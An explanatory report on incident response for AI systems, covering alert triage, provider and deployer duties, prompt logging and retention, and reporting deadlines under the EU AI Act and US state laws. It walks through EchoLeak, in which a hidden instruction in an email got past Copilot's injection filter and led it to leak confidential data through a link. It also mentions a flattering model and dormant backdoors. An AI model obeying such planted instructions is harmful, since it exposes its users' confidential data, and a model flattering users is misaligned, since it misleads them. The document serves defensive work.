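The evidence for monitoring itself is only slightly better. Naveed and colleagues found nine live evaluations among 78 sources, and another 24 sources report offline or controlled tests. The response to an alert still depends heavily on people.

Preparedness surveys are weak evidence of whether that response would work. Meghnagi and colleagues quote a 2026 survey by their own firm, Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject. In it, 74% of organisations expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents by 2027, but only 21% claimed to have a mature way of governing them. They don't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. OWASP quotes a 2025 survey by McKinsey, another consultancy, in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. Neither survey figure measures whether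 a company could disable a tool within an hour. The interviews that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 are better documented, but they covered only 28 organisations and took place before today's language-model products existed.

The service with 10 million requests a day raised about 10,100 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 840 hours, or 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If a second check reduced the alerts to 186, reviewing them would still take two analysts a day, not counting the time needed to investigate real attacks.

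Under Microsoft's playbook for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services, investigators should treat a jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation of one, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is worth checking, but heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that many.

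Some of the response can be automatic. Under one of OWASP's example rules, the system quarantines an API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to the model, after more than 50 failed content checks from one network address within ten minutes. Under another, the system blocks any output that looks like a password and replaces the credentials. The first rule could cut off a customer who is testing a new product, and the second could break other software that still uses the old credentials. Blocking one output is much easier to undo, so a company could automate that step and leave the other two to a person until it has measured how often the rules are wrong.

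Language models can help analysts with the reading, but Meghnagi and colleagues point out that safety filters may block a model from examining an attack prompt. They recommend having another model ready for investigations, for example one whose weights the company can download and run in isolation. Microsoft warns that responders may have to view violent or exploitative material for days, which can harm their health and judgement. It recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and acknowledges that this reduces a team's capacity. An estimate based only on minutes per alert is therefore too low for such work.

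### What provider and deployer need from each other

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the split between provider and deployer. Copilot can read a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email an employee hidden instructions for Copilot. The email was worded as if it addressed a person, so it got past the filter for prompt injection. When Copilot processed it, the instructions made Copilot put confidential data into a web link. An unusual link format got past another filter, and quirks in two other Microsoft products let the data out. The employee didn't have to click on anything. OWASP reports that no customers were compromised and that Microsoft has fixed the weakness, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

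Suppose an attacker had used it first against a law firm. The firm would be the deployer and Microsoft the provider.

| | Law firm | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The email, and records of who used Copilot, when, and which files it opened | The code and filters that failed |
| Can change | Employees' access to files, and whether they can use Copilot | The filters, the handling of links and the model |
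| Can't do alone | Repair the filters | Judge how much harm the leak of a particular file would do |
| Needs from the other | The cause, the repairs made and a timetable for further controls | The original email, the times and the accounts involved |

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. Deployers are responsible for prompts, filtering within their own application and detecting incidents. In this case, the law firm would have to notice that a filter it couldn't inspect had failed.

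OWASP advises deployers to demand a detailed report from the provider after an incident and to check their contract for audit rights and a duty to report breaches, but by then it is too late to add these terms. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence, so a deployer without a suitable contract depends on the provider's goodwill. The contract could require the provider to label every answer with the model version, announce updates, keep the old version for a set period and respond to questions within a fixed number of hours.

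A deployer can do some checking without the provider's help. OWASP suggests sending the model the same test inputs regularly and watching for changes in its answers, which may indicate an unannounced update, poisoning or unauthorised fine-tuning. The test can't show which of these happened, but it gives the deployer a date to ask the provider about. OWASP also recommends verifying the answers a compromised model gave, using another provider or an internal check. For a lender, this could mean reviewing every loan decision since that date, which requires a record of which decisions the model influenced.

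### Prompts as evidence and as private data

The most useful record of a prompt injection is the full text the model received, but that text often contains names, medical details or company secrets. According to Microsoft, AI systems often log little, delete records quickly and remove identities by default, which protects users but makes it harder for investigators to establish what someone saw or how an attacker manipulated the system.

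One compromise is relying mainly on metadata, which describe an interaction without its full content. Microsoft (2026) takes this approach in its Copilot and Azure playbook. The investigator first establishes who used the system, when, and which services were involved, then what data the system accessed, and then considers the alerts in that context. In the refund case, the metadata would show that the assistant opened the planted page just before the payment, but not what the page contained at the time. If the attacker had since restored the original text, the shop couldn't replay the attack.

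CoSAI's list of attributes to log goes further and includes the text of prompts and answers, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and the model version. Meghnagi and colleagues also want to keep prompts and outputs, but to treat them as sensitive data, with strict access controls, a limit on how long they are kept and masking where possible. They add that a log is no use to an investigation if the company has no legal right to keep it.

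Choosing how long to keep prompts is difficult. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a company discovering that attackers have been exploiting a prompt injection for three weeks. If the company deletes prompts after 14 days, it has lost the records of the first week, including the first successful attack. Keeping everything for a year would preserve those records, but a thief who broke into the archive would get a year of private conversations.

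Masking can also remove the evidence. If the shop's logging software replaces every bank account number with "[ACCOUNT]", an investigator can no longer tell from the log that the payment went to a stranger. The software could instead replace each number with a code computed with a secret key, so that the same account always gets the same code. An investigator could then see that five refunds went to one account, and only somebody with the key could check which account it was. But replaying the masked text may not reproduce the attack, because the model would receive a different input.

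The shop could keep metadata for a year and full prompts for 60 days, and save flagged interactions separately for longer. It would suspend deletion for the accounts and dates under investigation, and two people would have to approve access to the unmasked text. These periods are illustrative, and the shop would need legal advice on them. If an attack raised no alert and the shop discovered it three months later, only the metadata would remain. CoSAI advises companies to decide their retention aims when they design the system.

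### The deadlines now in force

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. High-risk systems include those used for credit assessment, recruitment and critical infrastructure. The time limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists the same two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits in its account of the draft guidance. (It also mentions updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days, which are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but not in Article 73.)

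| Rule | Who must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
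| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, has complicated the start date of Article 73. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for systems built into products such as machinery and toys is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

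The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system and the duties to keep logs. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so by this account it still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Meghnagi and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the Act's reporting duty was becoming an operational reality that year, but they didn't mention the postponement.

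The Omnibus didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. The code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet those duties. SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

Older laws may impose shorter limits. If an attack exposes personal data, the EU's GDPR normally gives the responsible organisation 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. CoSAI and Meghnagi et al. also list separate rules for essential services and financial companies. A bank whose AI assistant leaked customer records might therefore have to report one incident to several authorities, each with its own form and deadline.

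All of these limits are short compared with the weeks Anthropic needed to find its faults. Article 73 allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report, which it requires even if the AI system is only reasonably likely to have caused the harm. It also forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider tells the authorities first. Switching off a tool and copying the model should be allowed under that rule, but retraining the only copy without telling them first would not be.

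Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that under Article 26 a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duty in Article 73 passes to the deployer. A lender that rents its credit model should therefore know before an incident whom to call at the provider and which authority to contact.

### Attacks that no one has to report

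The definitions of an incident leave out many of the attacks that monitors are meant to detect. OWASP's is the broadest and includes any AI behaviour that leads to harmful or "risk-elevating" outcomes, with or without an attacker. Meghnagi and colleagues count only events in which somebody uses an AI-specific method that traditional security systems can't identify. Their definition would exclude OpenAI's flattering model, which involved no attacker, and probably a model file swapped by someone using a stolen password.

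Article 73 covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If poisoned data made the lender's model reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider would have to report it once the rules apply. The provider probably wouldn't have to report a competitor copying the model with 1,150 queries, even though credit assessment is a high-risk use. The definition also excludes a backdoor that a scanner finds before anyone has used it, and a weakness like EchoLeak that researchers report before it harms a customer. The shop's refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't cover its stolen payments.

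The rules for the largest models have different gaps. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy them without triggering that part of the law. Under the EU code, the theft of weights can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but an ordinary jailbreak or planted document would rarely cause harm close to that scale.

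Operators will therefore learn little from regulators' figures about how common extraction, dormant backdoors and small thefts are. They will have to estimate those rates from their own investigations or from voluntary sharing. CoSAI recommends sharing, but says companies are often reluctant because they would first have to remove personal data from the records.
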